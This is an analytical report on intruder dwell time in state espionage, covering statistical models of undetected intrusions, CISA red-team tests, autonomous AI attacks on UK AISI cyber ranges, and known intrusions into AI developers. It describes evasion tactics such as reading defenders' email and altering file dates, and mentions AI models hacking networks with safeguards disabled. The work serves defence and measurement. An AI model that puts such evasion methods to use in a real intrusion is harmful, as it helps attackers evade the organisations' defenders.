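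Companies also disclose selectively. F5 reported its break-in to investors as a material incident, meaning one important enough to affect their decisions. An intruder who leaves with nothing may never appear in such a filing. Intruders who stay longer usually have more time to take something the company has to report. The Microsoft intrusion lasted only seven weeks and still became public, but Microsoft was one of the world's largest companies and the intruders had read its leaders' email. An intrusion of the same length at a small software firm might have attracted no attention.

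Retellings make the stays sound slightly longer still. Techzine's headline *Hackers were two years inside F5* rounds up a period of 19 to 22 months, and Muncaster turns Sygnia's "near-decade" into a decade. Retellings also tend to describe the whole period as spying, even when, as at F5, the intruders may have been inactive for much of it.

Secrecy partly offsets this bias. A company that missed an intruder for years has more to be embarrassed about than one that found an intruder in a week, and may try harder to keep the case quiet. The details of NXP's case became public only in November 2023, nearly four years after its discovery, and the victim of Operation Highland is still anonymous. Some victims have probably kept equally long cases secret. There are probably too few of these to cancel out the attention that long cases receive, since short intrusions are far more numerous in Mandiant's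 records and hardly ever become case histories.

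## Staged attacks with a known start date

Famous cases overstate the typical stay, and response firms' records leave out intrusions that nobody finds. Staged attacks avoid both problems. In a red-team assessment, authorised testers break into an organisation and behave as a real intruder would. They know exactly when they got in, so lost logs cannot shorten the measured stay, and the results include attacks that nobody notices.

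The US agency CISA runs such tests, often in two phases, and has published a few of the results. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a three-month test at a critical infrastructure organisation in which the team first tried to avoid detection and then tried to trigger a response. The second phase helps to show whether the defenders missed the team because it was stealthy or because they would have missed almost any intruder.

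The table covers four organisations that CISA tested.

| Organisation (year of report) | Advance notice | Time unnoticed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large critical infrastructure organisation (2023) | Requested the test; certain staff knew | The whole test | Detected nothing, even when the testers tried to attract attention |
| Large federal agency (2024) | None, except to a few staff | At least five months | CISA told the security team |
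| Government organisation (2026) | Requested the test | The whole test | CISA told the organisation |
| Water organisation (2026) | Requested the test | 2 to 20 minutes | Security staff isolated the infected computers |

Three of the four organisations missed the testers entirely or for months, including the one in the 2023 report, which had what CISA (2023) considered a mature security posture. But four results are too few to estimate how often this happens. Even if CISA had picked the organisations at random, the share that would miss its testers could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all.

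### Five months inside a federal agency

The 2023 test of the federal agency most resembles state espionage, because CISA designed it to imitate a government's hackers and to measure how long they could stay in the network. CISA published the results in July 2024.

The testers first entered through a web server that lacked a security update. This gave them control of a group of servers running the Solaris operating system, but no way into the Windows network that most staff used. They got into that network by sending employees deceptive emails until someone opened a malicious file. They then found a former employee's list of passwords on an open internal file share. Two of the accounts on the list had wide administrative powers, and nobody had changed their passwords in more than eight years.

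With these, the testers took over the whole Windows network, reached the agency's most sensitive servers, and moved on into a partner organisation. After meeting their first objectives, they began to imitate less skilled attackers to provoke a reaction. After five months they told the agency's security team about the intrusion. The team had not asked CISA about any suspicious activity and did not appear to be investigating.

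Five months, or about 150 days, is longer than Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage in 2025. The five months is also a minimum, because the testers revealed the intrusion themselves.

CISA describes the team as undetected throughout, but the target agency's staff and software picked up parts of the attack. EDR blocked several of the testers' tools, including the file in the original phishing email, but staff did not always read EDR alerts daily. System administrators spent weeks looking into odd behaviour on the Solaris servers without telling the security team. The testers watched them search, moved their own software elsewhere and carried on. The agency's forensic analysts wrote a report on the web server break-in but missed how far the testers had spread.

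As at HPE, the dwell time therefore depends on what counts as detection. It would be shorter than five months, perhaps much shorter, if it were measured only until the first administrator became suspicious.

The test also gives unusually direct evidence that investigators can underestimate dwell time. The agency kept its logs for only 60 to 90 days, so an investigator relying on them after five months would have put the start two to three months too late. The testers had also changed the dates on some of their files, which led the agency's analysts to misjudge when events had happened, and in a real intrusion nobody could have corrected them.

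CISA attributes much of the failure to how the agency searched. The agency's staff looked for known tools rather than suspicious behaviour, and they were used to catching their own testers, who always worked in similar ways. When they found one of CISA's programs, they wrote a search rule that uncovered several similar files but none of the six other families of remote-control software the team used. A fault once caused one of these programs to send 8 gigabytes of traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's tools did not classify it as unusual.

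The staff also revealed active investigations to the testers by discussing them through accounts on the network that the testers controlled. The testers could also read some of the rules meant to catch them. Midnight Blizzard looked for the same kind of information in Microsoft's email.

### The same testers, two different results

In August 2026 CISA reported on two tests it had run simultaneously, at a government organisation and a water organisation. The testers entered both by persuading employees to open malicious links or files (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*).

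At the water organisation, three employees did so. The security staff investigated the resulting alerts and disconnected the three computers from the network after 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

EDR also raised alerts at the government organisation, but the testers, who were reading the security staff's email, could tell that nobody acted on them. The alerts were rated low and medium severity and were hidden among thousands of false alarms, some rated higher. According to Paganini (2026, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*), the organisation learned of the break-in only when CISA told it afterwards.

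Both organisations had monitoring software that raised alerts, so the difference between them depended on whether staff could pick out the real alerts and were ready to act on them. Dwell time is therefore hard to predict from a list of the security products a company owns.

The water organisation's defenders did less well in the second half of the test. Because they had detected the first break-in, contacts at the organisation who knew about the test gave the testers a machine inside the network, with the access they would have had if nobody had noticed them. The testers then gained wider privileges and reached sensitive business systems and cloud services. The defenders detected them again only when they reached a machine on the border of the network that controls physical equipment. Paganini reports that by the end the testers had taken full control of the Windows network at both organisations.

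The same security team therefore caught an intruder on an employee's computer very quickly but took longer to catch one already inside the network. Spies who enter through an edge device, as the BRICKSTORM intruders usually seem to have done, skip the stage where this team was quickest.

Neither organisation had a process for cancelling stolen access tokens, which keep a user logged in. An intruder with a stolen token may be able to keep using a cloud service after the victim has found and cleaned the infected computer. This is another reason the recorded dwell time can be shorter than the real one.

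### How closely the tests resemble espionage

Testers have to finish within months, so their results cannot include stays as long as the 393-day average for BRICKSTORM intrusions. The deadline also makes them act more often than a patient spy would, which gives defenders more chances to notice them.

The rules of a staged attack make the attackers easier to catch in other ways. At the federal agency, CISA's team promptly told its contacts about the missing update it had used to get in, a strong hint that no real intruder would give. The agency still took more than two weeks to install the update and did not examine the affected servers thoroughly. The team also left all logs in place, which real intruders do not always do. A capable spy in the same network would probably have been at least as hard to find.

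Other features of the tests may make intruders seem harder to detect than they usually are. Staff who know about a test can help the testers, as they did at the water organisation. CISA also needs an organisation's cooperation to publish, and may prefer to publish failures that others can learn from. Starks calls its latest report rare and notes that few have appeared since the first in 2023. Organisations that request a test may differ from those that don't, though the federal agency made no such request, because CISA has the legal power to test it without warning. A software company with better control of its passwords might have done better than that agency.

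The tests are therefore poor evidence of how often a spy would stay hidden for months at a well-defended technology company. They are much more useful for learning why defenders miss intruders, because the testers can compare everything they did with everything the defenders saw.

### AI as the attacker

AI models can now carry out some staged attacks without human help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to test this ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its most difficult range in every completed run. AISI had not planted a route for them to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for each model.

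| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The range took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and it followed many recommended defensive practices. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. However, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

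Nobody was defending the network, however, so the result does not show how long the models could have stayed hidden. AISI says its ranges in general lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. Without such penalties, a model can keep trying noisy approaches. The water organisation's staff, who isolated computers within 20 minutes, might have stopped the same model near the start.

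The result is more informative about speed. Companies that found their own intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases took a median of 9 days to do so. An intruder who needs 15 hours to take over a network would usually finish before such a company noticed, and could already have copied its data. Because the attack is also cheap, an intruder who loses access can afford to try again many times, so removing the intruder may gain the victim less time than before.

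AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for these tests. A state would have to get around those safeguards or use another model, such as one with public weights that it can modify freely. AISI found that these open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks in 2025 and closer in early 2026. It cautions that this finding does not predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps in ability since then.

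Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, provides some evidence on evasion, the skill that matters most for dwell time. It includes 22 short challenges in attacking networks, finding software flaws and evading defences. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once, so it left at most two of the evasion challenges unsolved. But a model can fail several times before solving a short challenge, while a spy must stay hidden for months, when any single failure may alert the victim.

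### AI as the defender

Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep up. This is an expert's judgement and does not measure detection times. Martin also points out that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks.

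CISA's tests suggest that AI could shorten dwell time by examining every alert and connecting related ones. At the government organisation, the alerts already contained the evidence, but staff could not pick it out from thousands of false alarms. At the federal agency, EDR had caught several tools, but people did not always read its reports. Software that did this work might have exposed the testers early in both cases.

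AI would have helped less with the federal agency's other problems. It cannot examine logs that an organisation has deleted or never collected. The agency's defenders also left one kind of outgoing traffic unmonitored because they believed their parent organisation was watching it. And an AI system that reported its suspicions through the compromised network would have warned the testers, just as the human staff did.

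A fair test would run the same staged attack against similar security teams with and without AI help, and compare how long each took to notice. It would also have to count false alarms, because a system that flagged everything would detect the testers within minutes. Its users would then have the right alerts but be unable to find them, as happened to staff at the government organisation.

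## What undetected intrusions do to the statistics

CISA knew which organisations had missed its testers, but an incident response firm sees only intrusions that somebody has found, and often only the later part of those. The table lists six ways this distorts published dwell times, mostly by making spies look easier to catch than they are.

| Distortion | Published dwell times are | Data that would help to bound it |
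|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever finds some intrusions | Too short | Thorough searches of randomly chosen companies |
| The earliest logs have expired | Too short | For each case, whether the start date is the real entry or only the oldest trace |
| A new campaign has had no time for long stays | Too short | Entry dates, and a few years' wait |
| The number of intrusions is growing | Too short | Figures grouped by year of entry |
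| Searches catch intruders partway through long stays | Often too long | How each case came to light |
| Some victims never hire a response firm | Too short or too long | Compulsory reports with reliable dates |

### Two models with the same median

Let T be the dwell time, in days, of an espionage intrusion that somebody eventually detects. Mandiant's 2025 median for T is 122. Two simple models illustrate how very different sets of intrusions could have that median. Neither is fitted to data, because Mandiant does not publish individual cases.

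The exponential model assumes that an intruder runs the same risk of discovery every day. *Command & Control* (2014), a review of how malware communicates and how defenders detect it, offers some support for this. Security tools have to work at the moment of a break-in to catch it as it happens, but an intruder who is already inside can be caught after making a single mistake. If the chance of making that mistake is small and the same each day, the share of stays longer than t days is 2^(−t/122), and the daily risk is about 0.57%.

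In the lognormal model, the logarithm of T follows a bell curve. The model suits a mixture of careless intruders, whom defenders find quickly, and careful ones, who stay undetected for years. Its second parameter, the spread, is the standard deviation of that logarithm. With a spread of 1.5, about two-thirds of stays last between 27 and 547 days.

| | Exponential | Lognormal, spread 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
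| Median | 122 days | 122 days |
| Mean | 176 days | 376 days |
| Longer than one year | 13% | 23% |
| Longer than two years | 1.6% | 12% |
| Longer than five years | 0.003% | 3.6% |

The lognormal model predicts about seven times as many stays of more than two years, so a company worried about a spy who stays that long learns almost nothing from the median alone.

The lognormal model is probably closer to the truth. The median stay across all of Mandiant's 2025 cases was 14 days. An exponential model with that median predicts that about one case in 70 million will last more than a year, but about 25 of the firm's 412 cases did. Much of this discrepancy comes from mixing ransomware with espionage, but spies also differ in skill, and their victims differ in how well they watch for intruders. Mandiant also describes multi-year stays in four separate espionage campaigns. Among 50 espionage cases,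 a rough guess at Mandiant's 2025 total, the exponential model predicts fewer than one stay of more than two years, and the lognormal model predicts about six.

Long tails are also common in related data. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites Householder and colleagues' study of 3,164 software flaws for which someone had published attack code. The median time to publication of the code was 2 days, and the mean was 91 days.

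The spread of 1.5 is still a guess. A spread of 2.1 roughly reproduces the long stays among all of Mandiant's cases. For espionage, it would raise the mean to about three years without changing the median, and put about five of 50 cases beyond five years. Mandiant found only one case of any kind that long in 2025, so 2.1 is probably too wide for espionage.

### Intrusions that nobody finds

Suppose that nobody ever finds a share u of all intrusions. Let F(t) be the share of detected intrusions that come to light within t days. Detected intrusions make up 1 − u of the total, so the share of all intrusions that come to light within t days is (1 − u) × F(t). The median over all intrusions is the day on which this share reaches one half:

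F(t) = 0.5 / (1 − u)

If u is 30%, the right-hand side is 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71, so the median over all intrusions is the day by which about 71% of the detected ones had been found.

| Share never found | Median over all intrusions, exponential | Median over all intrusions, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 122 days | 122 days |
| 10% | 143 days | 150 days |
| 20% | 173 days | 197 days |
| 30% | 220 days | 285 days |
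| 40% | 315 days | 521 days |
| 50% or more | None | None |

If defenders miss more than half of all intrusions, there is no day by which they have found half, so the median time to detection has no finite value. The typical time to find a spy therefore cannot be about four months if defenders miss most spies.

Mandiant's published duration bands are enough to estimate, without a model, how undetected intrusions affect the median for all types of intrusion together. In 2025, the median for its cases was 14 days, and 61.6% were detected within 30 days. If more than about 19% of such intrusions are never detected, the median for all of them, detected or not, exceeds 30 days. If more than about 43% are never detected, it exceeds six months.

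The formula measures how long intrusions go unnoticed, which can differ from how long intruders stay. A spy who copies one file and leaves the next day may never be noticed. A large undetected share could therefore include many short visits, which the formula cannot distinguish from decade-long stays.

The value of u for espionage is unknown, and CISA's four published tests are too few to supply it.

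### Start dates lost with the logs

Expired logs shorten the recorded length of detected intrusions, which affects the mean much more than the median. Suppose every company kept 360 days of records, and investigators recorded any longer stay as 360 days. The median would still be 122 days in both models, because changing a 900-day stay to 360 leaves it in the upper half. The mean would fall from 176 to 153 days in the exponential model, and from 376 to 167 in the lognormal model. The two models differ mainly in their longest stays, so expired logs would hide most of the difference between them.

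Shorter log retention would affect the median too. If no evidence lasted more than 90 days, neither a recorded stay nor the median could exceed 90 days. Mandiant's median for espionage cases was 122 days, so in at least half of them investigators found traces at least 122 days old. Lost logs can only make a recorded stay too short. If they were the only source of error, the true median for the detected espionage cases in Mandiant's files would be at least 122 days.

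Survival analysis is a standard statistical method for handling incomplete durations. It treats a case with a missing start as having lasted at least as long as the records show. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) uses it to study how long known flaws remain in software projects, and gives the usual formula, the Kaplan-Meier estimator. For each day on which at least one case ends, let n be the number of cases that have lasted at least that long and d the number that end that day. The estimated share of cases that last longer than t days is the product of (1 − d/n) over all such days up to day t.

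In a hypothetical set of seven intrusions, the recorded stays are 20, 60, 90, 122, 180, 300 and 500 days, and the ordinary median is 122. If the company in the 90-day case keeps logs for only 90 days, the intruder may have arrived much earlier.

| Recorded stay | Cases lasting at least this long | What happens | Estimated share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 7 | Detection | 6/7 = 86% |
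| 60 days | 6 | Detection | 86% × 5/6 = 71% |
| 90 days | 5 | Records run out | 71% |
| 122 days | 4 | Detection | 71% × 3/4 = 54% |
| 180 days | 3 | Detection | 54% × 2/3 = 36% |

The estimated share first falls below half at 180 days, so one uncertain start date moves the median from 122 to 180.

The same problem appears in data on indicators of compromise, the internet addresses and file fingerprints that security firms circulate as signs of an intruder. In *Learning When to Say Goodbye* (2023), many indicators had creation dates at the start of the records because the real dates were unknown. After a Kaplan-Meier correction, the best length of time to watch for an indicator increased.

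Response firms could publish the same correction for dwell times if they marked which start dates were the actual dates of entry. The correction would probably still be too small, because it assumes that intrusions with missing start dates lasted about as long as the rest, and intruders who erase logs are likely to be better than average at hiding.

### New campaigns and growing numbers

Investigators who study a campaign a year after it began cannot observe a two-year stay. They will have found the intruders who were caught quickly, while those who take longer to detect will still be inside. Suppose the intruders in a campaign break into new companies at a steady rate, and the time each victim takes to find its intruder follows one of the two models.

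| Age of the campaign | Found so far, exponential | Median so far, exponential | Found so far, lognormal | Median so far, lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 58% | 67 days | 54% | 53 days |
| Three years | 84% | 101 days | 76% | 82 days |
| After every victim has found its intruder | 100% | 122 days | 100% | 122 days |

After one year, the recorded median time undetected is about half the final median, even though victims will eventually find every intruder. An early report on a new group will therefore tend to make its members look easier to catch than they are.

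Data from breach notices in the United States are similarly incomplete for recent periods. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) found that, among breaches affecting more than 500 Californians, it took two quarters for 65% of those from early 2012 to be reported, and three quarters for the same share of those from late 2021. Anyone counting recent breaches has to allow for those still unreported.

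Growth in the number of intrusions skews yearly statistics toward short stays, because the long stays that end in a given year began when intrusions were less common, and the short ones began more recently. If the number of new intrusions doubled every year, the median among those detected in any one year would be about 91 days in the exponential model and 73 in the lognormal, although the true median stayed at 122. If intrusions became rarer, the yearly median would be higher than the true one.

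Steady growth in the number of intrusions would shorten the published median by the same amount every year, so only accelerating growth could produce a downward trend. Mandiant could remove the effect by grouping cases by year of entry instead of year of detection. Readers would then have to wait several years for each group to be reasonably complete, and Mandiant would still put some cases in the wrong year because their start dates had been lost.

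### Searches that find intruders in progress

When investigators publish a way to detect a backdoor, many companies search for it at about the same time. A long intrusion is more likely than a short one to be in progress during such a search, so it is more likely to be found, an effect statisticians call length bias.

Suppose two intrusions begin every month, one lasting 30 days and one lasting 300. On a typical day, one short intrusion and ten long ones are in progress, so ten of the eleven intrusions found by a search that day would be long, although only half of all intrusions are. In general, if f(t) describes how common stays of length t are, their share of the intrusions found by a search is proportional to t × f(t).

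The recorded dwell times are less inflated than this suggests, because a search cuts each intrusion short, on average halfway through what would have been its full length. In the exponential model, this exactly cancels the length bias. The intrusions a search finds would have lasted 352 days on average, but the search finds them after an average of 176 days, which is the mean for all intrusions. Length bias raises the recorded average only if some intrusions last much longer than the exponential model predicts.

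This may have happened with BRICKSTORM. Suppose again that a campaign gains victims at a steady rate for three years. Among the intrusions that victims find in the ordinary way, the average stay is 143 days in the exponential model and 140 in the lognormal. A single search of every victim at the end of the three years would catch the remaining intruders after an average of 174 days in the exponential model and about 324 in the lognormal. Intruders whose true median stay was only 122 days could therefore produce an average not far below the 393 days that Mandiant reported, and a few unusually long stays could account for the difference.

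Yoder and colleagues do not say how each victim learned of its intruder, so it is unknown how much of the 393-day average comes from such searches. They report that several customers found the backdoor by scanning their backups. A backup can reveal an intrusion that has already ended, but the bias remains because a longer intrusion appears in more backups.

Investigators could correct for the bias if they recorded which cases came from searches and when each intruder got in. In a campaign that gains victims steadily, the number of intruders a search finds who got in 200 days earlier is proportional to the share who stay undetected for at least 200 days. The ages of the intrusions found in one large search would therefore show how quickly intruders get caught, including those who stay for years.

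### Victims outside the response firms' files

Some companies find an intruder and never hire a firm such as Mandiant, so their cases are missing from published dwell times. Those with strong security teams may catch spies early and deal with them without outside help, which would make the published figures too long. Others may lack the money for an investigation, or prefer not to know how long the intruder was there. If their intruders stayed longer than average, the published figures are too short. Nobody has published enough data to tell which effect is larger.

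Compulsory reporting could settle this, because it would cover victims whether or not they hired anyone to investigate. Existing laws are a poor substitute. California publishes notices from organisations that lost residents' personal information, and *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks* (2022) used them to model how long breaches take to identify. But 36.65% of the notices lacked either the date of the breach or the date of identification. A company that loses only source code or research usually has no loss of personal information to report, so much espionage would never appear in the notices.

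Public databases have similar gaps. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) examined one with 5,856 reports of disclosed breaches. The database has a field for the time from compromise to discovery, but its field for the time of compromise, when filled in, only repeats the incident date. A useful reporting rule would require the entry date, the detection date, and the evidence for each.

### How long software flaws stay secret

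Research on zero-days, or secret software flaws, faces many of the same problems. As with a hidden intruder, researchers can measure how long a flaw stayed secret only after someone else finds it. But zero-day researchers have had access to flaws that were still secret as well as exposed ones.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses records of 207 exploits from a single anonymous source. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of one or more flaws. For 127 of the exploits, the researchers knew when the source had found the flaw and whether it had since become public. They used survival analysis, so a flaw that was still secret after six years counted as having lasted at least six years.

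The exploits had a median life of 5.07 years. A quarter lasted no more than 1.51 years, and a quarter lasted at least 9.53. Many flaws were still secret when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart could not calculate a mean from the data alone. They assumed an exponential model for the missing part of the curve, which gave a mean of 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84.

Other models, including a lognormal, also fitted the data reasonably well. Even with 127 cases, some of them still secret, the researchers had to rely partly on judgement about the longest lifetimes. Mandiant probably has fewer than half as many espionage cases, and none that went undetected, so its data give little basis for estimating how many spies stay hidden for years.

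The same study found that others discover and disclose a median of about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws within a year, though the yearly rates varied widely. The share was 0.87% over 90 days and about 40% over the full 14 years. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that different people discovered the same flaw at a rate of 12.7% across more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, and that the rate reached 21.9% for Android. The two studies are hard to compare because Ablon and Bogart followed one source's secret stock, while Herr and colleagues looked at reported flaws.

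Researchers have also measured directly how long attackers use secret flaws. According to *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bilge and Dumitras searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before the flaws became public. These secret attacks had lasted from 19 days to 30 months, with an average of 312 days. The old records revealed attacks that nobody had noticed at the time, but only through flaws that eventually became public, so the figures leave out attacks through flaws that are still secret.

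Since these studies, AI has probably shortened the time that flaws stay secret. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared technology firms that had early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with Chinese firms that did not. After the firms with access began using the model, they more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the Chinese firms. The chance that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when it became public fell by about 70%. This suggests that defenders were finding many flaws before attackers did. However, Mosk could observe only disclosed flaws, not how many remained hidden.

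Better searching can also raise the recorded ages of flaws. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that people reported severe flaws at least a decade old in widely used code several times as often in 2026 as before. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found that the average life of flaws in open-source packages had grown from 1,056 to 1,956 days, even as community efforts increased. Such a rise could come from slower discovery or from people finally finding the oldest flaws.

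Dwell times could behave the same way. If companies got much better tools for finding spies, they would first uncover intruders who had been inside for years, and the published median might rise even as detection improved. It would fall later, once companies had found the long-hidden intruders.

### Estimating the number of hidden intruders

The distortion from undetected intrusions is the hardest to bound, because investigators have no records of them. Biologists face a similar problem when they count animals they cannot all see. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains their method, capture-recapture. They catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If every animal is equally likely to be caught, the share of the second group that is tagged is about equal to the share of the whole population caught the first time.

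Suppose two teams separately search the same companies for spies. One finds 60 intrusions, the other finds 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 60 intrusions, so it probably finds about a third of all intrusions. Its own 40 finds are then about a third of the total, which makes the total about 120. The general formula is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap:

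60 × 40 / 20 = 120

Starting from the other list also gives an estimate of about 120. The first team found half of the second team's intrusions (20 of 40), so the 60 it found in all are about half of the total.

The two lists together contain 80 different intrusions, so neither team found about 40 others, a third of the total. If a third of intrusions go undetected, the 122-day median would rise to 244 days in the exponential model and about 336 in the lognormal.

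The method's assumptions would probably not hold for spies. Because stealthy intruders are likely to escape both teams and careless ones are likely to appear on both lists, the overlap would be too large and the estimated total too small. If the first team removes the intruders it finds before the second team looks, few can appear on both lists, and the estimate would be too large. The teams would have to search at the same time without sharing results, and victims would have to leave known intruders in place until both teams had finished.

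Two teams searching for intrusions would better estimate how many they had missed if they used different tools. With the same software, they would miss more of the same intrusions, and so would underestimate that number. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI models could find flaws that another AI system had already discovered. No single run found most of the flaws, but repeated runs did, and spreading the runs across different models worked better still because the flaws each model missed only partly overlapped.

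Another approach uses a random sample. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023) estimates how many business accounts attackers had taken over. The researchers had a list of known cases, but it was incomplete because users often change their passwords without telling anyone. They used a random sample of accounts to estimate what share of all cases the list contained. If a list has 1,000 cases and the sample suggests that it covers a quarter of the total, the total is about 4,000.

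To estimate how common undetected espionage is, investigators would have to choose companies at random and search each one thoroughly, including its edge devices and backups. This would be expensive. If spies were inside 2% of companies, 500 searches would find about ten compromised companies, even if the searchers missed none.

Researchers seem to have applied these methods far more to software flaws and network data than to how long intruders stay. *Novelty Detection in Network Traffic* (2023), for example, mentions the time until a data breach as a suitable subject for survival analysis, but uses the method to select useful features of network traffic. Capture-recapture is also established in quality control. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that it requires counts of the defects that each of two inspectors found alone and of those that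 both found.

Staged attacks could show how much a search misses. Suppose authorised testers secretly enter 20 of the companies before the search begins, and the searchers find 16 of these intrusions. They have missed a fifth of the staged intrusions, so investigators would increase their count of real ones by a quarter. The result would probably still be too low, because testers with a few months to prepare are likely to be easier to find than a state's best intruders.

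## What is known about intrusions into AI developers

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state-sponsored intruder spent months inside a frontier AI developer's network. The best-documented incidents are smaller, and no published account shows that a government was responsible for them.

| Incident | Length of access | When someone noticed | Who noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
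| A hacker read an internal OpenAI forum | Not published | By April 2023 | Not published | July 2024 |
| Suppliers' contractors used Anthropic's models without permission | Several weeks | April 2026 | An outsider | August 2026, possibly April |
| A security firm reached OpenAI's private code in a test | Not published | Not published | Not published | By 18 September 2026 |
| An employee allegedly hid a recorder in an OpenAI meeting room | About 2 days | About 30 September 2026 | OpenAI's security staff | 13 October 2026 |

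### The incidents

A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its AI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024). Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*). The New York Times revealed the breach on 4 July 2024, more than 14 months later.

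Verdict also reports that the executives believed the hacker was an individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may well have been right, but the published accounts do not give their evidence. Either way, the hacker took the kind of material that makes a long stay worthwhile for a spy.

A few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers, whose workers rate and correct AI models' answers, exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform. They obtained an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access remained open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors did not reach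 model weights, customer data or the company's core networks.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) describes a handful of people in a private online forum who had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. This may be the same incident, but no published account confirms that.

In September, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI during security testing and reached some of its private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). The case does not show how long a hostile intruder could have kept that access.

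In a case of alleged spying by an insider, OpenAI security staff found a recorder hidden behind a television. OpenAI judged that it had been there for about two days, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI旧金山办公室高管会议室发现隐藏录音设备 涉案员工被捕并解雇* (2026). Prosecutors have charged an engineer, who has not been convicted and whose motive is unknown. *Espionage Comes For AI* (Bhutia, 2026) describes this as possibly the first confirmed case of spying inside an AI firm.

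None of these incidents is a public example of a developer catching a hidden intruder in its network through its own monitoring. Developers may have caught such intruders without announcing it.

### Why the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence

A developer might not know that it has an intruder, or might know and not disclose it. Three of the four organisations in CISA's published tests did not detect the testers for months, or at all. OpenAI kept the forum breach from the public for more than a year, and the details of the intrusion at NXP took nearly four years to become public.

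Frontier developers have probably become much more attractive to spies in the past few years. An intruder who got in during 2025 and stays for two years would still be inside.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no long intrusion has happened. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has spent at least six months inside one of the leading developers. The lack of a public case lowers that estimate only to 44% if 20% of such intrusions would be public by now (0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.9), and to 17% if 80% would be. The 20% figure seems closer to the truth, given how slowly the cases above came out.

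Public disclosure may become more likely now that Anthropic is a listed company. Listed companies in the United States have to tell investors about a material break-in, as F5 did. But they do not have to report an intrusion they have not found, and they may decide that the theft of some research notes is not material.

### What developers say they can resist

Anthropic has been the most explicit about which attackers it does not expect to stop. Its stronger set of protections, called ASL-3, covers its most capable models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says these should protect model weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes three kinds of attacker:

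- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example through new attack methods or by recruiting an employee
- about ten non-state groups with resources or backing on the scale of a state
- sophisticated insiders, including anyone with lasting access to systems that process the weights

The BRICKSTORM intruders, who used at least one zero-day, would fall under the first exclusion if they targeted Anthropic. The exclusion means only that Anthropic does not claim its protections would hold against such intruders, and it could still act against them.

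According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, Anthropic still excludes sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks, and says no frontier developer can currently stop them. It expects the problem to get harder, partly because it is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and partly because stealing the weights becomes more attractive as it closes other ways to exploit its models, such as training a copy on their answers.

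Some of the ten controls in the February report address weaknesses that intruders used in earlier cases. Hardware security keys make stolen or guessed passwords much less useful, which would have hindered the group that got into Microsoft through a test account. Anthropic also makes privileged cloud users log in again every hour and rejects sensitive operations from unapproved networks. These measures limit what an intruder can do with a stolen access token, which was a weakness in both organisations CISA tested in 2026.

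Other controls would do less against an intruder trying to stay hidden. Anthropic allows only approved software to run on employees' devices, but the BRICKSTORM intruders mostly avoided such devices. Anthropic has not published the caveats it attached to six of the ten controls, so outsiders cannot tell how completely it applies those six.

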